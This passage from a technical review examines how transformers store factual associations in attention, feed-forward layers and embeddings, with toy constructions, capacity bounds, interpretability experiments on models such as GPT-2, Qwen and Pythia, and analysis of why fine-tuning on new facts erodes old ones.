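| "Bernard" | 4 | 0 |
| "Colin" | 0 | 4 |
| "born in" | 2 | 0 |
| "lives in" | 0 | 2 |

Adding the two rows for any question gives the right country. But this would no longer work if the table included someone who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Astrid's facts require "born in" to favour Singapore more than "lives in" does, and the new person's facts require the opposite. No set of strengths can satisfy both if the head always gives the two tokens equal attention. The head would have to divide its attention differently for different people, or the model would need a feed-forward layer.

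### Storing facts in the feed-forward layer

In the construction for Theorem 4, attention only copies the subject into one half of the final position's vector and the relation into the other half. The feed-forward layer stores all the facts and looks up the one that matches this subject and relation.

In a small example, the first half of the input vector is (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, and the second half is (1, 0) for "capital" and (0, 1) for "currency". The layer has one neuron for each of the four facts. The neuron for France's capital has input weights (1, −1, 1, −1), followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

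| Question | Vector from attention | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| France's currency | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Japan's capital | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Japan's currency | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 |

The neuron responds only to its own pair, and its output weights add the value for Paris but no support for the euro or Tokyo. The layer could also store the table with Astrid and her opposite, because each pair has its own neuron.

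Using one neuron per pair is wasteful because it requires SR neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a similarly simple layer with orthogonal embeddings, and the layer's width grows with the number of subjects times the number of answers. Nichani and colleagues instead spread each fact over many neurons with random input weights, so a width of about SR/d can be enough.

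### How large the model has to be

Theorems 3 and 4 give sizes that are sufficient for perfect recall. In the table, $H$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ is the dimension of each head, and all sizes omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Facts in attention (Theorem 3) | Facts in the feed-forward layer (Theorem 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension d | At least the larger of R and D | Can be far smaller than S, R or D |
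| Total head dimension $H d_h$ | At least S + R | At least S + R |
| Feed-forward width m | No layer needed | At least the number of facts that share the most common answer |
| Feed-forward size md | No layer needed | At least SR |

Both columns require a total head dimension of S + R, because attention has to select the subject and relation from among the noise tokens wherever the facts are stored. A head selects its tokens by comparing them with a single vector, the sum of their embeddings, and a vector with d dimensions can combine only about d embeddings before they become hard to tell apart. The model therefore needs enough heads, or large enough ones, to cover every subject and relation. If the heads miss "France" or pass on a noise token, the feed-forward layer gets the wrong key, which a larger layer would not fix.

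The condition on d in the first column arises because one vector for "capital" has to support every capital. When there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, attention needs a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, as the feed-forward layer does. With few relations and many answers, the guarantee for attention requires far more weights. Suppose 64,000 people have six attributes with 800 possible values each. The feed-forward condition requires about 384,000 weights, one per fact, while the attention conditions together require about 51 million. These sizes are sufficient, but a better use of attention might need fewer weights.

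### The minimum number of bits

No design can do much better than these constructions, because the weights have to hold all the information in the table of facts. Theorem 7 applies this to a single memory with N keys, each with one of M equally likely answers. To reach zero loss, the memory needs at least N log₂ M bits. If it has only B bits, its loss is lowest when it stores the B/log₂ M most frequent keys, and that loss is at least log M times the combined frequency of the others. When frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α above 1, the loss cannot fall faster than $B^{1-\alpha}$.

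Theorem 8 gives the bound for the toy task. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a constant c between 0 and 1, a model with zero loss needs

$$B \;\ge\; SR \log_2 D + (1-c)\, RD \log_2 \frac{|V|}{D}$$

bits. The first term is the information about which of its relation's D answers belongs to each subject. The second is the information about which tokens in the vocabulary are answers to each relation at all.

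For 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation, the first term is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072 bits. That is three bits for each of the 1,024 facts, which matches a direct count, since there are 8¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill in the table. The loss per fact on the plateau is also three bits (log 8, or 2.08 nats), so a model on the plateau has learned the information in the second term but not yet the information in the first.

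The bound applies to the attention and feed-forward weights together, and either can store the bits. It excludes the embeddings, because the theory treats them as fixed before the model sees any facts.

### What trained models can hold

Theorems 3 and 4 show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers with Adam for 16,384 steps, using sequences of 32 tokens. Within each family of models, they fixed the ratio of attention weights to feed-forward weights and varied the embedding dimension. In the standard ratio, a third of these weights are in attention. For each model size, they searched for the largest table of facts the model could recall with at least 99% accuracy.

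For all the shapes, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of weights. The trend was similar with 4 or 16 heads, when every fact had its own answer, and when there were many more subjects than relations.

A second experiment kept the table at 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation and varied the number of attention and feed-forward weights separately. Models with a smaller feed-forward layer could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights, and vice versa. This trade-off stopped working when attention became too small, as the requirement for a total head dimension of S + R would suggest.

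Because the total number of weights mattered, Nichani and colleagues conclude that a model can store facts in attention and the feed-forward layer at the same time. The evidence is indirect, since the heatmap shows only which combinations of sizes succeed, and two models with the same accuracy could store the same fact in different places.

Wong examined which attention weights matter most, using models without a feed-forward layer. He measured the size of a table by its rank, the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the table. Each pattern is a product of one number per subject, one per relation and one per answer. Regularities lower the rank. For example, the six facts about Astrid, Bernard and Colin, together with the currencies of Malaysia and Singapore, make eight facts with a rank of 5. Wong estimated an attention layer's rank as at least the embedding dimension plus the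 number of heads times the width of their value and output matrices. The estimate leaves out the width of the query and key matrices because they only select what the head attends to.

He then trained small attention layers on random tables of up to 200 facts, in 3,947 pairings. How much a layer could memorise depended heavily on the definition of success.

| Required for a fact to count | Largest table rank memorised, compared with the layer's estimated rank |
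|---|---|
| Right answer ranks first | About 8 times, in some of the smallest layers |
| Probability of at least 75% | 3 to 4 times |
| Probability of at least 95% | 1 to 2 times |
| Probability of at least 99% | Less than 1 time |

Nichani and colleagues counted an answer as right if it ranked first, so a stricter test would probably have lowered their measured capacities too. The last row may also reflect too little training, since the final gains in probability take the longest.

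When Wong kept the combined width of the four matrices constant, accuracy rose as he shifted width from the query and key matrices to the value and output matrices. This fits the attention-only construction, where the output-value matrix stores the answers. But Wong's inputs contained only a subject and a relation, so the query and key matrices had no noise to filter out. Narrowing the query and key matrices could reduce accuracy more in Nichani and colleagues' task.

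### Stored facts that the model cannot use

A feed-forward layer can contain a fact that the rest of the transformer fails to retrieve. Garcia and colleagues trained a block with only attention, froze it, and inserted frozen feed-forward layers of different widths that had already learned a set of facts. Given exact keys, a layer recalled all its facts if each right answer scored highest, even by a tiny margin. The complete transformer needed a wider layer, where the right answers led by a clear margin, because attention passes slightly inaccurate keys to the layer.

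A transformer could also bypass a feed-forward layer that already stores the facts and memorise them again in attention. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) introduces a measure, fact-adaptive accuracy, to distinguish transformers that use the inserted layer from those that bypass it. A set of restrictions was enough to make the trained transformers use the layer. One restriction fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity, so they could not store facts.

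Vural and colleagues found that training can also fall short of the theoretical capacity on long sequences. On short ones, their transformer with a feed-forward layer came close to the best possible capacity.

### Swapping parts between trained models

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested more directly which part of a trained model holds its memories. They trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of weights, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per weight.

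For the swap, the researchers trained one-layer models on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps and then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, the models predicted the new sequences well but had forgotten the old ones. The researchers then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

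If the old sequences had been stored mainly in attention, replacing the attention weights should have removed them. The feed-forward weights therefore held at least part of the memory. The new attention weights, though trained on entirely different sequences, must also have supplied keys that the old feed-forward layer could use.

Other tests support this division of labour. A simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 unseen sequences the model was reading when it used the attention output, but well below 50% accurate when it used the feed-forward output. When Nguyen and colleagues froze attention and trained only the feed-forward layer on new sequences, the model memorised them better if its attention had trained for longer beforehand. Models with all attention weights set to zero failed to learn the sequences.

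The width of the feed-forward layer also affected the loss. The loss was much higher when the layer was narrower than the model's embedding dimension, but widening the layer beyond that helped only slightly. Past that width, adding feed-forward weights is a poor substitute for a larger embedding dimension, so here too one kind of weight can replace the other only to a limited extent.

A better-than-chance result after the swap can still be far from full recall. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, which would show how much the attention weights store. In addition, the task favours the feed-forward layer. In the attention-only construction, the output-value matrix stores answers under each subject's key, but these sequences contain only two different tokens, 0 and 1, in 100 positions, so the matrix has very few keys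 to use. The experiment shows where a transformer stores bit sequences, but a transformer trained on thousands of distinct subjects might make more use of attention.

### Facts in the embeddings

The theorems about attention and feed-forward storage assume that the embeddings are random and fixed. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let a one-layer transformer learn its embeddings, so it can store facts there as well as in the attention and feed-forward layers. In their construction, the embedding of "France" contains the vectors for Paris and the euro, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one that matches the relation.

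For N subjects and R relations, an embedding dimension of about R log N is enough, and the feed-forward layer can be about as narrow. The total number of weights is still similar to that in the other constructions, but most of them are now in the table of subject embeddings.

Models trained by gradient descent developed this structure. Their subject embeddings were approximately sums of answer vectors, and the dimension they needed grew as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave the subjects embeddings suited to a completely new table of facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, so the layer had learned how to select an answer and held no facts about particular subjects.

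Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the tasks differ. A sequence of bits has no single token whose embedding could store its contents, whereas every subject in Ravfogel and colleagues' task has its own token. Most names in ordinary text fall in between, because they are made up of several tokens that also appear in other names. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a similar structure could form in the middle layers of a language model, once the model has combined the parts of a name. Earlier attention or feed-forward layers would then have to supply the facts that a single token's embedding cannot hold.

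## Where do trained language models keep their facts?

In the toy experiments, where facts were stored depended on the task, and the bit sequences and single-token subjects were not much like ordinary text. To find where pretrained language models store facts, researchers disturb parts of a trained model and measure how much worse its recall gets, or they train only some of its weights.

### The case for feed-forward layers

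Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each neuron of a feed-forward layer as a small memory, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Human readers found a recurring pattern in every neuron's passages, such as the topic of television shows. In the upper layers, the word a neuron's value favoured matched the word that followed its top passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. But most of the patterns were phrases or topics, not facts about particular subjects.

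In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its internal vectors. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the saved vectors to see how much of the lost probability returned.

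Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up facts about the subject and that later attention layers copy them to the position where the model predicts the answer.

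They tested this by writing new facts into the model, using the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. To make the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" return a new value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris", they changed the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where C is a sum of the outer products of many other keys with themselves. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share, which limits interference. The edited model also gave the new answer to reworded prompts.

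A successful edit does not prove that the old fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

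This comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others, so an edit can work in a different layer from the one tracing identifies.

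### Three tests on four model families

Most of this early work used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. They ran three tests at the last token of each fact's subject.

- **Restoration** repeats causal tracing. It measures how much of the information needed for the answer is in the output of an attention or feed-forward layer.
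- **Severing** puts back a clean vector at the subject but keeps the output of one attention or feed-forward layer as it was in the noisy run. It measures how much of the recovery depends on what that layer does with the clean vector.
- **Knockout** uses no noise. It sets the attention or feed-forward outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, then counts how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

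For the severing results below, Choe and colleagues chose the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing feed-forward | Early layers that stood out in restoration and knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 31% | 70% | Feed-forward |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% | Feed-forward |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% | Attention |
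| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 84% | Attention |

Severing points to feed-forward layers in all four models. The other two tests give the same result for GPT-2-XL and LLaMA, but they point to early attention in Qwen and in the DeepSeek model, which is built on Qwen. Choe and colleagues trust knockout more. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer by other routes, but not a severed feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time.

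The design of the severing test suggests another reason the two tests disagree. Suppose "Space" and "Needle" are one token each. The test restores the vector at "Needle", but "Space" is still noisy. Attention at "Needle" reads that noisy "Space" with or without severing, so severing attention changes little, even if the model needs attention in a normal run. The feed-forward layer reads the restored vector, so severing it can change much more. In the restoration test, by contrast, the attention output comes from the clean run and contains information from a clean "Space". We should expect this disagreement if early attention gathers the name and feed-forward layers look it up.

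Gathering the tokens of a name cannot be the whole explanation, though. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which have nothing to gather, and early attention still stood out in Qwen. Attention can also attend to its own position. Its output-value matrix may then store something about the subject, or it may just pass on the subject's identity in a form that later layers can use as a key.

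None of the three tests can distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure whether useful information passes through a layer, not whether it came from that layer's weights. For example, setting attention to zero would ruin recall even if the feed-forward layers stored every fact, because those layers would then receive the wrong key.

Other experiments also suggest that feed-forward and attention layers work together. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much more removing a group of layers affected factual words than function words such as "the". On the paper's scale, the difference was 9.9 for feed-forward layers, 7.1 for attention layers and 9.8 for both. Removing both should do more damage than removing one if each holds its own share of the facts, but not if they are successive steps of one lookup, because breaking either step is then enough to make the lookup fail.

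*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored components in a different kind of model, which fills in masked text over several passes. Restoring only the first attention layer gave a score of 0.24, restoring only feed-forward layers 1 to 8 gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. According to the paper, this is consistent with feed-forward layers looking up what attention has written at the subject. But the combined score is slightly below the sum of the separate scores, so two independent contributions would explain the results about as well.

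Feed-forward layers also play a part in recall in Qwen. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found a few neurons in the early feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular people or things and that the model uses to recall facts about them. The evidence was weaker in the six other models tested.

Nobody has explained why Qwen differs. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward layer width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none predicted the result. The difference does not exactly follow model family. Early attention also mattered in the restoration test for GPT-2 Large and in the knockout test for LLaMA-3.2-3B, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

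### Training only one part of the model

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) froze some of a trained model's weights and tried to teach it new facts by training the rest. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not answer at all. They also tested it on other known facts outside the training set.

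| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

The model learned nearly as many new facts with only its feed-forward layers trained as with all its weights trained. When only attention was trained, it learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. The last column shows that the damage to old facts occurred when the model learned new ones.

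Here fine-tuning could write new facts into feed-forward layers but not into attention, although Choe and colleagues found early attention important in the same Qwen family. The two findings are compatible if attention supplies the keys and the feed-forward layers hold the values. Results from Nguyen and colleagues' hybrid models, which combined old feed-forward weights with new attention weights, also suggested this division.

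A shortage of attention weights is unlikely to explain the 1.0%. This model has about 150 million outside the frozen layers, and in the toy theory about 51 million were enough for a table of 384,000 facts. Attention may instead learn facts more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues chose the learning rate partly by how quickly the model learned new facts, and a rate that suits the whole model may be too low for attention alone. Training attention for longer, or at a higher rate, would test this.

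The experiment is less informative about pretraining. A pretrained model already has attention layers that gather names and pass them on, so changing the values in the feed-forward layers may be the quickest way to add a fact. At the start of pretraining, neither the keys nor the values exist, and both kinds of layer learn at once. The transformer without feed-forward layers memorised a full set of biographies, so attention can learn facts under those conditions. To find out which part learns facts when both are available, researchers could pretrain a model on invented biographies and then swap its attention or feed-forward weights for those of a model trained on different people.

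Even for fine-tuning, the table shows which weights can learn the facts when trained alone, not how much each set of weights contributes when all are trained together. Restoring the original attention weights after full fine-tuning would show how many of the new facts the model still recalls.

### Do real models add up support from subject and relation?

In the attention-only construction, only the right answer gets support from both the subject and the relation. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked for this pattern in Pythia-2.8b with 106 prompts covering ten relations.

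Every component adds its output to the final vector, so they could split an answer's score into one contribution per component by treating a normalisation step as a fixed scaling. They then split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from. They called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

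The table gives each component's share of the right answer's score but omits some components that lowered that score. The last two columns give the loss for two relations after removing a component's direct contribution.

| Component | Answers it supports | Share of the score | Loss, "is in the country of" (0.51 before) | Loss, "has the capital city of" (1.41 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
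| Relation heads | Answers that fit the relation | 24% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Feed-forward layers at the last token | Answers that fit the relation | 30% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The subject heads behave much like those in the construction. One of them supports "basketball" after Michael Jordan's name even when the prompt asks for his country. Answers that fit only the subject or only the relation can therefore rank high. When asked for the country of the Colosseum, the model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania fits only the relation and Rome fits only the subject, like Tokyo and the euro in the question about France's capital.

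This shows how the model combines its support for an answer, but not where it stores the facts. In the construction, the answers come from the subject head's own weights, whereas in Pythia the subject heads read a vector that earlier layers have already processed. If Meng and colleagues are right, feed-forward layers have already added the facts to that vector, and the heads only extract them. Chughtai and colleagues measured direct contributions at the last token, so their 30% for feed-forward layers leaves out any facts those layers look up at the subject.

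The results are also evidence against the other construction, in which a feed-forward layer uses the subject and relation together as a single key. The model cannot combine the two at the subject, because the relation comes later in these prompts and a token has no access to the tokens after it. The model could combine them at the last token, but there the feed-forward layers promoted many countries or sports about equally and did not single out the correct one.

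Subject and relation were less cleanly separated in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. A head that attended only to the relation tokens still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, this preference disappeared. The model had evidently copied information about the person to the words "plays the sport of" before the head attended to them.

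Purely additive support also cannot store the facts about both Astrid and someone whose countries of birth and residence are the reverse of hers. The prompts do not test this, because no subject appears with both of the relations that have countries as answers. One of those relations is about landmarks and the other is about people. Asking for people's countries of birth and residence would show whether real models need more than addition.

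### One fact, several entries?

So far, this report has treated each fact as a single entry that a model uses to answer every question about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tests this assumption with six kinds of task, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from four options and judging whether a statement is true. If every task used the same entry, a model that can complete "The capital city of France is" and can handle multiple-choice questions should also choose Paris from a list.

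The researchers followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They counted a fact as learned on a task when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings. They considered the model competent at a task once it had learned a quarter of the facts on it. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model had not learned the fact on a second task by the time it should have. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

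| Task | Share of facts that had carried over from other tasks in time |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72% |
| True or false | 65% |
| Open question | 50% |
| Fill in the blank | 47% |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | 42% |
| Sentence completion | 32% |

A single memory could produce some of these failures. The model only has to score Paris above three other cities to choose it from four, but it has to score Paris above the rest of the vocabulary to complete the sentence. As training strengthens one entry, the model would pass the easier test first. In line with this, facts that the model first learned on a multiple-choice task carried over to tasks other than true-or-false in only 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts first learned on a task that requires producing the answer. It is harder to explain with a single memory why facts in the second group sometimes failed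 to carry over.

The researchers then searched four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact on one task. In OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy on that task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy for the same fact on other tasks, and for other facts on the same task, changed by at most 8%. When the researchers replaced the country's name with meaningless letters, restoring the set's original activity recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The sets for different tasks barely overlapped, even when the search allowed overlap.

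A shared store with a general readout for each task would not contain such sets. Removing part of the store should damage the fact on every task, and removing a readout should damage every fact on its task. However, the search favored sets whose removal left other tasks and facts intact, so it would have missed a shared store. A model could have both a shared entry for France's capital and extra weights that help with particular kinds of question.

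In Gemma-2-9B, the sets contained only feed-forward neurons and no attention heads. The search penalized including a head far more than including a neuron, because a model has about a hundred times as many neurons as heads, so the absence of heads is only weak further evidence for feed-forward storage.

In associative memory terms, the key for a fact may include the form of the question as well as the subject and relation. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering could then try more than one key. Removing the set for the task at hand cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at naming the countries of landmarks by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another task cut accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly and by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first.

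## Why does fine-tuning add new facts slowly and damage old ones?

When Kaplan and colleagues froze parts of a language model, it lost old facts only if it also learned new ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already found this link in PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They first sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers. They put each question into ten prompts and, for each prompt, collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

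They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and its test accuracy had dropped.

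A simple formula fitted the test accuracy, in percent, well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\, k - 8.3\, n .$$

Here k and n are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half causes a drop of about 4 points, which matches the measured drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The test included many questions that the model could never answer, so overall accuracy understates the damage to its recall of old facts. The next table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning.

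| Training facts, by the model's answers before fine-tuning | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 95.6% | 55.8% |

A wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning is a forgetting error.

### Learning to use facts takes few examples

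Fine-tuning on known facts teaches a model to answer questions with what it already stores. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that this can take very few examples. In its task, a prompt lists two subjects with their answers and then a third subject without one, such as "Einstein, Germany; Newton, England; Curie". The model has to name the relation and then give Curie's answer. A frozen feed-forward layer stores all the facts, and training changes only how much attention each position gets.

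Suppose the four tokens "Einstein", "Germany", "Newton" and "England" get attention $v_1$ to $v_4$. If some other relation pairs Einstein with England and Newton with Germany, the right relation's lead over it is proportional to

$$(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4).$$

With equal attention this is zero, and the model can't tell the two relations apart. Training has to give one pair more attention than the other, and the same attention weights then work for every subject in the memory. The number of training prompts needed for 99% accuracy therefore grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough.

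The proof relies on a hand-built memory and on training examples that state the relation, and the model never stores a new fact. To add new facts, a model needs at least one example for each, because only examples about a new city, for instance, can show which country it is in.

### One training step in a linear memory

The damage to old facts follows from the update rule for a linear memory. Suppose the memory takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, on a new subject whose answer is a. The score of any answer y for an old subject then changes by

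$$\Delta\,\text{score}_y(\text{old}) = \eta\; u_y\cdot\Big(u_a - \sum_{y'} \hat p(y' \mid \text{new})\, u_{y'}\Big)\,(e_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{old}}).$$

If the keys have length 1, everything before the final bracket equals the change in the new subject's score. The old subject's score therefore changes by that amount multiplied by the overlap between the two subjects' keys.

For example, suppose a memory has stored that Milan is in Italy and now must learn that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. The possible answers are Italy, Greece and Spain, and their value vectors are orthogonal with length 1. Milan's scores are 2 for Italy and 0 for the others, and the learning rate is 1.

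If the two keys don't overlap, Bergadena starts with a probability of one third for each country. The training step raises its score for Greece by 0.67 and doesn't change Milan's scores. If the keys overlap by 0.5, Bergadena starts with a probability of 58% for Italy, a wrong guess that training has to undo. The step raises its score for Greece by 0.79 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.58. Half of each change is also added to Milan's scores.

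| Scores on Milan's key | Italy | Greece | Spain | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| After it, overlap 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| After it, overlap 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 70% |

After one step, the memory still favors Italy for Milan. If training continues on Bergadena alone in small steps, the memory starts to favor Greece for Milan when the probability of Greece for Bergadena reaches about 92%. With two invented Greek cities, whose keys each overlap with Milan's by 0.5 but not with each other's, this happens when the probability of Greece for each city reaches about 63%. The more new facts there are, the less thoroughly the memory has to learn each one before it loses an old one.

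### Fine-tuning on new people

Zucchet and colleagues saw rapid damage of this kind in their biography model. After training it on 64,000 invented people, they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people only. Within a few hundred steps, the loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of their attributes right. By then it had learned very little about the new people, and it began learning about them only later. The damage was worse when there were more new people.

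Fine-tuning may damage old facts faster than it adds new ones because every step disturbs old facts, but only a few steps help any one new fact. With 4,000 new people and 128 biographies per step, each new person appears about once every 31 steps. The model also has to unlearn the overconfident answers it initially gives about the new people.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the feed-forward layers, where new key-value pairs would corrupt the existing ones. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the new names did not disrupt the attention circuit that looks people up.

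To test this idea, they trained a small feed-forward memory without attention. It had 256 hidden units and learned to match 8,192 random 64-dimensional keys to 30 possible values. Fine-tuning it on new pairs reproduced the main results, including the early collapse and the slow learning of new pairs. This shows that a feed-forward memory is enough to produce the pattern. It doesn't show whether overlap or a lack of space causes the pattern, because the memory was nearly full. Storing all the pairs takes about 40,000 bits, and the network has only about 33,000 weights.

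Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped restore what the model had lost, but it did not prevent the initial drop. One likely reason is the number of people. Even if every biography in the first 200 steps were about an original person, more than half of the 64,000 would not have appeared yet. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. If the original data is not available, a language model can generate similar text to replay. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, some lost recall returned even without replay.

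Fine-tuning on people who were already in the training data caused no such collapse. In the run with 8,000 celebrities among 128,000 people, the model recalled about half of the facts about everyone else. Further training on these rarer people raised that to nearly 70%. Their names came from the same lists as the names of new people, so overlap between names can't explain the difference. The size of the corrections might explain it. The model already gives many of the right answers for a half-learned person, so the bracket in the update rule is smaller than for a new person, for whom the model assigns high probability to wrong answers.

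Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on facts about one group of people after another. The model learned later groups more easily, probably because its attention had improved, but it forgot more each time the group changed.

### New names that resemble old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether overlap determines the damage in a pretrained model. In their standard run, they trained all the weights of Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with final accuracies of about 85% with the unknown facts and 96% without them.

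They then fine-tuned the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country, and varied only the places' names. In one case, the names recombined pieces of real ones, as "Bergadena" combines Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points if the names resembled real ones but by only about 4 if they were identifiers. With fewer new facts, the identifiers caused a drop of 0 to 4 points.

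The answers affected the drop much less than the places' names did. Replacing the countries with invented ones or identifiers still left a drop of 38 to 41 points for places with name-like names and 4 points for places labeled with identifiers.

In another test, Kaplan and colleagues made the recombined names less realistic by replacing one or two of their tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each kind of name and those for real cities. Cosine similarity equals the overlap when the vectors have length 1.

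| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts after learning 10,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

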